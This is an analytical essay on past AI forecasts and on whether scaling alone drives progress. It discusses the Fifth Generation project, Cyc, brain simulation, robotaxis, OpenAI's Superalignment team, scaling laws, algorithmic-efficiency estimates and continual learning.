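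The software was to use logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. From the fact that Socrates is a man and the rule that all men are mortal, it can derive that Socrates is mortal. The planners wanted the machine to perform 100 million to a billion such steps a second, at least a thousand times more than existing machines could, and planned to reach that speed by running many processors in parallel.

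By 1992 the institute had built machines with hundreds of processors that reached roughly the lower end of the target. It had also written an operating system and programs for tasks such as legal reasoning and circuit design, but no machine could converse or translate as the planners had hoped. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so fast that special logic machines offered little advantage. The ministry gave the software away, but few people wanted it.

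The engineers came close to their hardware target, but making logical inference a thousand times faster did not produce the expected abilities. The difficulty was obtaining the right facts and rules, and knowing which applied to an ambiguous sentence. Fuchi's team was right that AI would need parallel computers. The chips that run today's systems do thousands of calculations at once, but they multiply numbers for neural networks instead of drawing inferences from rules.

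### Writing down common sense

American computer companies responded to the Japanese plan by founding a research consortium in Austin, Texas, where Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984. Lenat thought AI programs failed because they lacked knowledge too obvious to put in an encyclopedia, such as that dead people stay dead and that a glass of water should be carried upright. His staff would enter this knowledge by hand, in a logical language. He expected that once Cyc had enough of it, the program could read ordinary text and learn the rest, with people acting mainly as tutors. He hoped to reach this point in the mid-1990s.

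Lenat's plan consisted mostly of laborious work. He accepted that the amount would be enormous and argued that nobody had found a way around it. He assumed that, with enough facts, the program would be able to read. But reading also required a new insight, because a program has to interpret a sentence before it can compare the sentence with what it knows.

Lenat's team worked on Cyc for four decades, first at the consortium and then at a separate company, Cycorp. By the time he died in 2023, they had spent well over a thousand person-years on the system and entered tens of millions of statements. Companies and government agencies used Cyc for some specialised work, and it could show the logical steps behind an answer. But it never became able to learn mostly by reading instead of from statements entered by hand.

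Language models later acquired a great deal of common sense from text, much of it through training to predict words. Lenat had planned the reverse order because he thought a program needed common sense before it could learn by reading, though nobody in 1984 had the computers or the text to try learning from text on a useful scale.

### A human brain by 2019

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years". Markram already led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was simulating small pieces of rat brain. His team would measure samples of cells, work out general rules for how they connect, and use those rules to fill in everything nobody had measured. A whole brain emulation, by contrast, would copy one person's brain connection by connection.

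In 2013 the European Union made the Human Brain Project, with Markram as its leading figure, one of two flagship research programmes. Its planned budget was about a billion euros over ten years. The project's formal commitments were broader and vaguer than the promise in Oxford, but simulation remained central. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow approach and its management. Many of them thought researchers still knew too little about the brain to justify simulating all of it. After a mediator largely agreed with the complaints about management, the project replaced its leadership and moved towards building shared tools.

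In 2015 Blue Brain published its best-known result, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 2.8 million times as many. The European project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers modelled on neurons, and an online platform for brain research. Its researchers also developed simplified models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. These models treat a patch of brain tissue as a single unit, so they are far less detailed than the simulation Markram had described.

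Lack of computing power does not explain the outcome well. Markram expected to need a supercomputer that could perform 10^18 operations a second, and the United States had one in 2022. But researchers still lacked most of the measurements needed to specify the simulation, and they had no way to check whether the rules for estimating the missing ones were right.

### The last few miles

The promises about driverless cars came from companies that already had cars driving themselves on public roads. In August 2012 Google reported that its test cars had covered 300,000 miles without an accident under computer control. A month later its co-founder Sergey Brin said that "you can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a taxi service by 2021. In April 2019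 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted more than a million robotaxis by 2020.

Google's mileage was good evidence that a car could handle ordinary driving, but poor evidence about rare events. If a car drives n miles without an accident, the 95% upper bound on its accident rate is about 3/n per mile. After 300,000 such miles, the true rate could still be as high as one accident every 100,000 miles. American drivers kill someone roughly once every 80 million miles, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its cars were at least as safe. Developers could handle most road situations fairly quickly, but then had to work through a very long list of unusual ones.

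All of these dates passed. Ford closed Argo AI, its self-driving technology partner, in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise. Cruise lost its California permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Tesla did not open its small service in Austin until June 2025. It put an employee in each car and began removing the employees in January 2026.

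Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's five-year deadline. Growth was slow at first, then very fast. Paid driverless rides in California rose from about 12,600 in August 2023 to more than 700,000 in March 2025, according to reports to the state's transport regulator. By early 2026, Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu had reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. Waymo's own comparison, covering 127 million miles, found about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

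These services still don't offer a car that can drive anywhere. Waymo's cars stay within areas the company has mapped, and can get advice from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of them stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road, and Waymo suspended its service. Within those limits, the original plan worked. Waymo still combines maps, laser sensors and cameras with software that predicts what other road users will do. Neural networks have taken over much of that software, but Waymo reached this point by improving the system it started with.

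### Four years to align a superintelligence

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, and the team was to find ways of doing this for systems much more intelligent than people. Its goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed, and promised the team 20% of the compute it had already secured.

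That promise was smaller than it sounds, because the 20% was a share of the company's computing capacity in July 2023. If capacity triples every year, that amount is less than 1% of the total three years later. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received even the promised amount and that the company repeatedly refused its requests.

The team did produce research, including an experiment, published in December 2023, in which a weak AI model supervised a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. GPT-4, trained on the often mistaken answers of a GPT-2-level model, performed far better than that model on language tasks, close to the level of GPT-3.5. This was an encouraging first result, but the method recovered much less of the stronger model's ability on some other tasks.

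In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team after ten months, moving its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products.

The project's four-year deadline is July 2027, so the forecast hasn't strictly failed, and alignment research continues at OpenAI and elsewhere. But the case shows a different weakness in the effort argument. Predicting a solution by a certain date because people are working on it assumes that they will keep working until then, and a company can end the work long before anyone learns how hard the problem was.

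### How the promised results arrived

| Goal | Promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World-champion chess program | 1967 | Achieved in 1997, by fast search on special chips |
| Useful machine translation | 1957–1959 | Widely available from the 2000s, by statistics and then neural networks |
| Computers that converse and translate | 1992 | Achieved about three decades late, by neural networks |
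| A program that gains common sense and learns by reading | Mid-1990s | Largely achieved around 2020, by language models |
| Simulated human brain | 2019 | Not achieved |
| Driverless taxis for the public | 2017–2021 | Small service in 2020, large ones by 2025, broadly by the planned method |
| Alignment of superintelligent AI | 2027 | Not achieved; OpenAI closed the team in 2024 |

Five of the seven goals have been reached, at least in large part, so a famous project's failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that the problem is insoluble. But the translation, conversation and common-sense projects used methods that did not lead to the eventual solution, so their staff and budgets were almost no guide to when the problems would be solved. Chess is a mixed case, because Simon and Newell expected a program to select a few promising moves as people do, while Deep Blue relied much more on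 fast search.

Driverless cars missed their dates by years instead of decades, probably in part because developers could measure what remained to be solved. They counted how often a safety driver had to take over, collected the situations that caused trouble and tested each new version on them. Dostert and Lenat had no comparable way to measure how much a new rule or fact advanced general translation or reading. However, one success is weak evidence that measuring progress helps, and several car companies had the same kind of measurements and still gave up.

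These projects are also a selected sample. People retell the Fifth Generation's failure because it was so visible, while projects that finish on time attract less attention. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan to sequence human DNA and was declared complete in 2003, although some difficult stretches remained until 2022. The Apollo programme put people on the moon within President Kennedy's deadline. The seven cases can therefore illustrate how such promises go wrong, but they are no basis for estimating how often that happens.

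Writers select the famous quotations from early AI in the same way. They often repeat a prediction that Life magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970, that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had denied saying it and that the article was full of errors. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found more cautious views. Only 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

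A missed deadline alone doesn't show that a project lacked an idea. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects, including railways, dams and computer systems, and only 8.5% finished both on time and within budget. Ordinary optimism is enough to explain why a robotaxi service opens three years late. But useful machine translation took half a century and came from people who had stopped writing grammar rules, which optimism doesn't explain.

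## Did larger neural networks show that scale is enough?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward), thought hand-written knowledge had lost out across most of AI, as it had in machine translation. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

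Sutton argued that researchers tend to plan as though their available computation will stay the same. If it did, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a general method that can use much more of it eventually overtakes the specialised one. By general methods he meant search and learning, and his examples came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recalled that researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess "were not good losers" when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching deeply.

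Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" improves on Moravec's argument by describing which methods benefit from faster machines. Cyc is a good example of a method that benefits less, because people spent decades entering its facts by hand. But logical inference is also a general method that uses computation, and the Fifth Generation project made it about a thousand times faster without producing a machine that could converse. Sutton advises researchers to prefer methods that keep improving with scale, but these are much easier to recognise afterwards.

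Rodney Brooks replied six days later in an essay, *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the best image-recognition networks of the time still contained human knowledge. Their designers had built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. People had also chosen each network's layout and labelled the training photographs. Human ingenuity was still necessary, but for designing networks and preparing data instead of writing rules. Brooks also doubted that Moore's law would keep supplying the extra computation.

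Brooks's main example later came to support Sutton's view, because transformers overtook the older networks without having that assumption about pictures built in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind report (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), says this happened only with training sets much larger than ImageNet, the standard collection of a million images. Brooks's broader point still holds, though, because people had to design the transformer too.

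Sutton wrote the essay that people cite most often in favour of scaling, but he doesn't think that scaling language models is enough. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models use enormous amounts of computation but also rely on a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He thought they learned to predict what a person would say instead of what would happen in the world, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

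### A law for guessing text

A language model starts by learning to guess the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how bad the guesses are. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, the loss for that token is −ln p. The overall loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

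Researchers at Baidu reported in 2017 that errors in translation, language modelling and image classification fell smoothly as training data grew. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found a similar pattern for language models over a much wider range. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

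This advice was wrong. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. They summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss on new text.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
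- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can always know which word comes next.
- A and a determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how quickly this part shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for the limited amount of text.

Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs and published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the last two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much compute. The next hundredfold increase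 would lower the loss only to about 1.75.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, using about the same training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that GPT-3 and Gopher had trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla trained on twenty. It attributes Kaplan's mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs. Other researchers have blamed the small size of the experiments and the way Kaplan's team counted parameters.

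Hoffmann's formula needed correcting as well. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, recovered much of the data from one of the paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted it badly. With their revised constants, the same tenfold increases reduce the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89. Their estimate of E is 1.82, slightly above the 1.81 that the original formula predicts for the larger model, so on the revised fit no model could reach that prediction. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further the predicted run is from the runs used to fit it.

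Larger models trained on more text do make better predictions, and developers can use this pattern to plan training runs. But a smooth curve can mislead people about results far beyond the range of the data.

### From better guesses to new abilities

To get from a scaling law to AGI, the argument has to go something like this:

1. With enough compute, developers can lower a model's loss to some level L.
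2. A model with loss L will have the abilities that AGI requires.
3. Therefore enough compute will produce AGI.

The scaling law supports only the first premise, because nothing in the formula refers to proving theorems or running a business.

There is a good case that lower loss brings some new abilities. Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel in which the last page names the criminal. A model that reliably predicts the name, without having seen the book, must in some sense have followed the clues. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view of AI as a whole in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

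Small improvements can also have large effects. If a task takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, a version with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the full version, with 175 billion, almost always did. Shah and colleagues cite later studies in which average scores on groups of tests rose fairly predictably with compute.

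But these links came from measuring finished models. Before the measurements, nobody could calculate what a model with a given loss would be able to do. When OpenAI published its chart of loss over time in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

The chart also shows that models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. It covers pretraining, the initial stage of training on text, and measures loss on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of the training data. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training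 and the shift to reasoning models, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the evaluation organisation METR, estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in measured ability has not sped up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact, because newer models train more heavily on code.

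Anthropic's models have also improved with little change in pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, as Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure the gap. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public parameters and fitted a line that predicts each model's ability from its pretraining loss and release date. At the same loss, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result may not hold for the leading companies' private models, but it suggests that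 Pachocki is partly right. Lower loss contributed to the progress, and a good deal of the rest came from things that a scaling law for pretraining leaves out.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

If scale alone had produced modern AI, most of the improvement should have come from more compute. Researchers have tried to check this by separating the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

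*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) begins by putting old and new models on one scale. They are hard to compare directly because old models score close to zero on new tests, and new models get almost everything right on old ones. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to give each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. A computer finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. Because many models were scored on several of the same tests, this works even for models that have no test in common.

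They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F in this way:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. The calculation has three steps:

1. Meta released its Llama models in several sizes, with the same methods within each family. Differences within a family therefore come from compute, and they give an average k of 0.168.
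2. With k fixed, b for the leading models rises by 0.297 a year.
3. An increase of 0.297 in b is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year in total. Better methods therefore account for slightly more than half of that gain, and extra training compute for the rest.

The figure of six is very uncertain. Separate estimates for the three Llama families are 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50. b also includes everything that isn't training compute, such as better training data and letting a model use more compute while it answers. Calling all of this "algorithms" may therefore overstate how much the algorithms have improved. Even so, the central estimate is twice the cautious figure of three per year that Genewein and colleagues used, and it implies much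 faster progress than Ajeya Cotra assumed in her 2020 forecast.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated which improvements were responsible. They trained small networks, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but using all the improvements together gave only a factor of 7.9, because their benefits partly overlapped.

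Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Before 2017 the leading networks for language were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. Gundlach's LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute typical of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the transformer's advantage at a factor of 352. Following Hoffmann's advice instead of Kaplan's gave another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together gave about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,400. The transformer supplied 72% of that on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

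This is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Chinchilla, and a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the figure of 352 considerably. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The gap may come from better data, other improvements or errors in either estimate.

If the result is even roughly right, the usual way of calculating effective compute is misleading, because forecasters multiply the growth of hardware by the growth of algorithmic efficiency as though each would continue without the other. Suppose developers train the same kind of transformer with more compute every year. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by about 63% a year, even though nobody has improved the design and it is no more efficient than last year's transformer. If the supply of compute stopped growing, this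 part of algorithmic progress would stop too.

The problem may be smaller for recent figures. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare new methods with those of the year before, not with the networks of 2012. In his invented example, a company that triples its compute in a year measures an algorithmic gain of about 3.3, a modest overestimate compared with the 2.5 from a fairer test at the old level of compute.

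Private data point the same way as Ho's central estimate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper made scaling laws famous, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were then the most capable available. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If training compute had grown fourfold every year from there, as it had for the largest training runs since 2010, a leading model of early 2026 would have used about 10^27.

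*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, but a reply there points out that "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more. The figure also excludes the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms, which use a great deal of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credits better algorithms for much of the recent gain.

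So the record doesn't support the claim that AI improved only because computers got faster. But the better algorithms could have come from routine work, and if they did, optimists were right to expect them.

### Were the new methods grind or insight?

The transformer is the most important test case. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in efficiency to many small changes, which would make software progress mostly slow, incremental work. *Algorithmic progress in language models* supports them. It found that the transformer improved efficiency sevenfold, about 20% of nine years' progress on a logarithmic scale, and that the rate of improvement did not clearly fall after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's share at 72% and describe progress as long periods of small refinements with rare changes of design in between. They can also explain why progress seemed steady after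 2017, because the transformer's advantage kept growing as companies bought more compute.

Neither estimate is conclusive. The earlier study relied on published models, where newer methods and larger budgets usually arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach's controlled experiments avoid that problem but were very small. The disagreement matters because a trend is much safer to extrapolate if it comes from many small ideas than if it rests mostly on one.

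However, even a large contribution counts as grind if work and money would reliably have produced it. Two useful questions are whether the ingredients already existed and whether other groups were close to the same result.

By this standard the transformer is a mixed case. The eight Google researchers who designed it took its central mechanism, attention, from translation networks of 2014. They removed the part that read text in sequence, which let chips process a whole passage at once during training. A month earlier, a team at Facebook had published another translation network that avoided reading in sequence. Several groups therefore knew what a new design should do, and somebody would probably have found a good one within a few years. But nobody in 2012 could have predicted when that would happen, or known that the advantage would grow with scale. At small sizes, the transformer would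 have looked like a useful but moderate improvement.

By Gundlach's figures, an LSTM trained with typical 2023 compute would have done only as well as a transformer trained with 1/352 as much. The compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so closing that gap would have taken a little over four years. This suggests, as a rough estimate, that if nobody had found the transformer or anything like it, language models would have been at least four years behind by 2023 and falling further behind.

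Reinforcement learning for reasoning looks more like the result of steady, laborious work. After pretraining, a model tries many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming exercises. It writes out its reasoning before each answer, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known such model, o1, in September 2024. Google had one by December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025.

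Reinforcement learning was decades old, and researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps. Shah and colleagues also cite work from 2021 in which board-game programs could trade training compute for extra search during play at a predictable rate. Earlier attempts had mostly lacked a pretrained model good enough to solve some of the problems by itself, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. In this case scale helped make an old idea work, much as faster computers had done for statistical translation.

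Yet no scaling law for pretraining predicted the gain. In Ho and colleagues' data, capabilities rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards, though their method for detecting such accelerations also gives a fair number of false alarms. They attribute the faster progress largely to reasoning models, which they call a "paradigm shift". Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, though the models also cost much more to run. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist adds that the rate of progress at first doubled only at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit a year later, while others credit AI's help with research.

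GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, comes closest to a test of scale without the new idea, because it had no reasoning training of this kind. It scored 2.09 on Ho's measure, well above GPT-4's 1.60, so greater size probably still helped. But o1-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model released five months earlier, scored 2.16.

Scale was therefore not enough with the methods of 2016. The networks of that time would have used the extra compute far less efficiently, and the training that produced today's reasoning models did not exist. Lanier was right that faster computers would need new ideas as well. Those ideas arrived within a few years of one another, while the field was growing rapidly, though critics had often inferred that the wait would be long. Amodei's hypothesis that clever techniques matter little fits reasoning training, which several companies got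 working within months, better than it fits the transformer.

A defender of the hardware-and-software argument can count both methods as routine improvement only if "routine" includes anything that a large, well-funded field discovers while compute is growing. The premise then becomes a prediction that researchers will find whatever is needed. The past decade is evidence for that prediction, but weaker evidence when nobody has the components of a solution.

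### Google DeepMind's reasons for expecting the approach to continue

Shah and colleagues made the most careful case for assuming that the current approach will continue. They needed the assumption to plan safety work, and they considered two ways it could fail. Progress could nearly stop before AI becomes dangerous, or a different approach could replace the current one.

Against the first possibility, they argue that compute, data and better algorithms have driven past progress, that all three could plausibly keep growing at their recent rates until 2030, and that this growth should continue to bring new capabilities. Their most detailed support is for the claim that growth could continue, which relies on a 2024 study of whether anybody could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, ten thousand times as large as GPT-4's. The study examined electrical power, chip supply,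 data and the time signals take to pass through a network, and found none of them likely to prevent such a run.

Shah and colleagues give the third step a single paragraph. They say it would be surprising if more compute and data stopped helping after such a long record of success, though they allow that it could happen. That record is a fair reason to expect further progress, but it doesn't show that the progress will include every ability AGI needs.

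They give three reasons to think no rival will replace the present approach. It has most of the money and trained people, its success discourages investment in alternatives, and no mature alternative shows similar promise. But they add that if the cost of training keeps rising exponentially, companies will have more reason to look for something cheaper. The first two reasons have the same weakness as the effort argument.

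The assumption is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Shah and colleagues define the current approach as scaling up compute and data, using learning and search, and inventing algorithms that make both more efficient. The transformer and reasoning training would both fit this definition. Their examples of a departure are systems that hardly learn and copies of human minds. Someone could accept their argument and also agree with Sutskever, who said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research.

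The report itself says that one problem may require a new idea. Shah and colleagues thought that language models were still much weaker than people at forming new concepts while working on a problem. Current designs give up some ability to reason in long sequences so that chips can train them in parallel, and the report suggests that sufficiently powerful reasoning during use may not arise "without significant architectural innovation".

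## Which problems are said to need new ideas, and where do they stand?

In his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever explained why he expected research to matter more than scale again. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what the models can do. He was puzzled that they did so well on difficult tests and so much worse in everyday use. A model might fix one programming bug by introducing a second, then bring back the first when the user complained. He compared the models to a student who practises 10,000 hours for programming contests and wins them, but isn't especially good at ordinary programming. He thought models generalise much worse than people, meaning that they perform less well in situations unlike those in their training. He guessed that within five to twenty years somebody would build a system that learns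 as well as a person.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Fortune (2025) reported. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist and has since left to start his own company. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, LeCun thinks language models have no internal model of how the world behaves, no grounding in the senses and no real capacity to plan. He said in 2024 that human-level AI might take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. The psychologist Gary Marcus doubts deep learning itself more than LeCun does, and wants to combine it with symbolic programs, which work with explicit facts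 and rules as Cyc did.

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat makes a more general objection in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). Like Brooks, he points out that people design the network and choose the training data. He adds that people also set the training goal and the measure of success, while the machine only adjusts its parameters. He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and argues that a system can't be generally intelligent until it does these human tasks itself.

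His example of the missing ability is a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. A program could try one arrangement after another, but there are almost 13 million ways to cover a full board. It is quicker to notice that the missing corners have the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Roitblat calls this an insight problem because no series of small improvements leads to the answer.

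He wrote that models could repeat such solutions from the web but could not solve an insight problem that nobody had solved before. That prediction has failed. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

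Roitblat's warning about tests has held up better. You can't tell from a score how a system found its answers. Suppose a system with a general ability would pass a test 90% of the time, and one that had merely memorised similar questions would pass 80% of the time. A pass is then hardly any evidence of the general ability. If the memorising system would pass only 1% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds in favour of the general ability by 90. Roitblat's argument is a good reason to prefer new problems with unpublished answers, though he goes too far in saying that benchmarks have no value for detecting a general ability.

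### A survey of AI researchers

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other physical AI, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people.

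The question asked about scaling up all current approaches, although The Decoder presented the result as doubt about language models. Many people would take scaling up to exclude new training methods, so someone who expected AGI from language models plus two or three inventions could have answered "very unlikely". The result is decent evidence that most academic researchers doubted that scale alone would be enough. The question gave no date, so the result is not a forecast of how long the missing ideas will take.

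The report found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, causal reasoning and the physical world, could not learn continuously, and lacked human-like memory for events. Other lists add data efficiency, reliability and learning from video. Some of these problems are shrinking steadily, developers have found ways around others, and a few have changed little.

### Continual learning

A company spends months training a language model, then normally stops changing its parameters before customers use it. The model can use whatever a customer tells it during a conversation, but it starts the next one with the same parameters and no memory of the first.

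Patel (2025) argued in June that models' inability to learn from experience was a "huge huge problem" and explained better than managers' caution why large companies weren't using AI to transform their work. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as picking out clips. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and learning what the audience liked, but with a model he could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. If all progress stopped, he thought, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

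The obvious reply is that a model could keep its experience as text, either by taking in a very long record of past work or by writing notes for itself to read later. Amodei favours the long record. Several leading models can already take in about a million tokens at once. A person who hears or reads 150 words a minute takes in 72,000 words, or roughly 96,000 tokens, in an eight-hour day, so a million tokens would hold about ten working days. Patel wanted an AI video editor to know his preferences as well as a person would after six months, which at the same rate means about 12 million tokens. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a record twelve times as long needs about 144 times as many comparisons. Some designs need less computation, and most of what an employee hears isn't worth keeping, so I think this looks more like an engineering problem that takes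 a lot of computation than an impossible one.

Notes are much shorter, but somebody has to decide what goes into them. Patel found that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change. He expected notes to work worse outside programming, where less of the relevant knowledge is written down.

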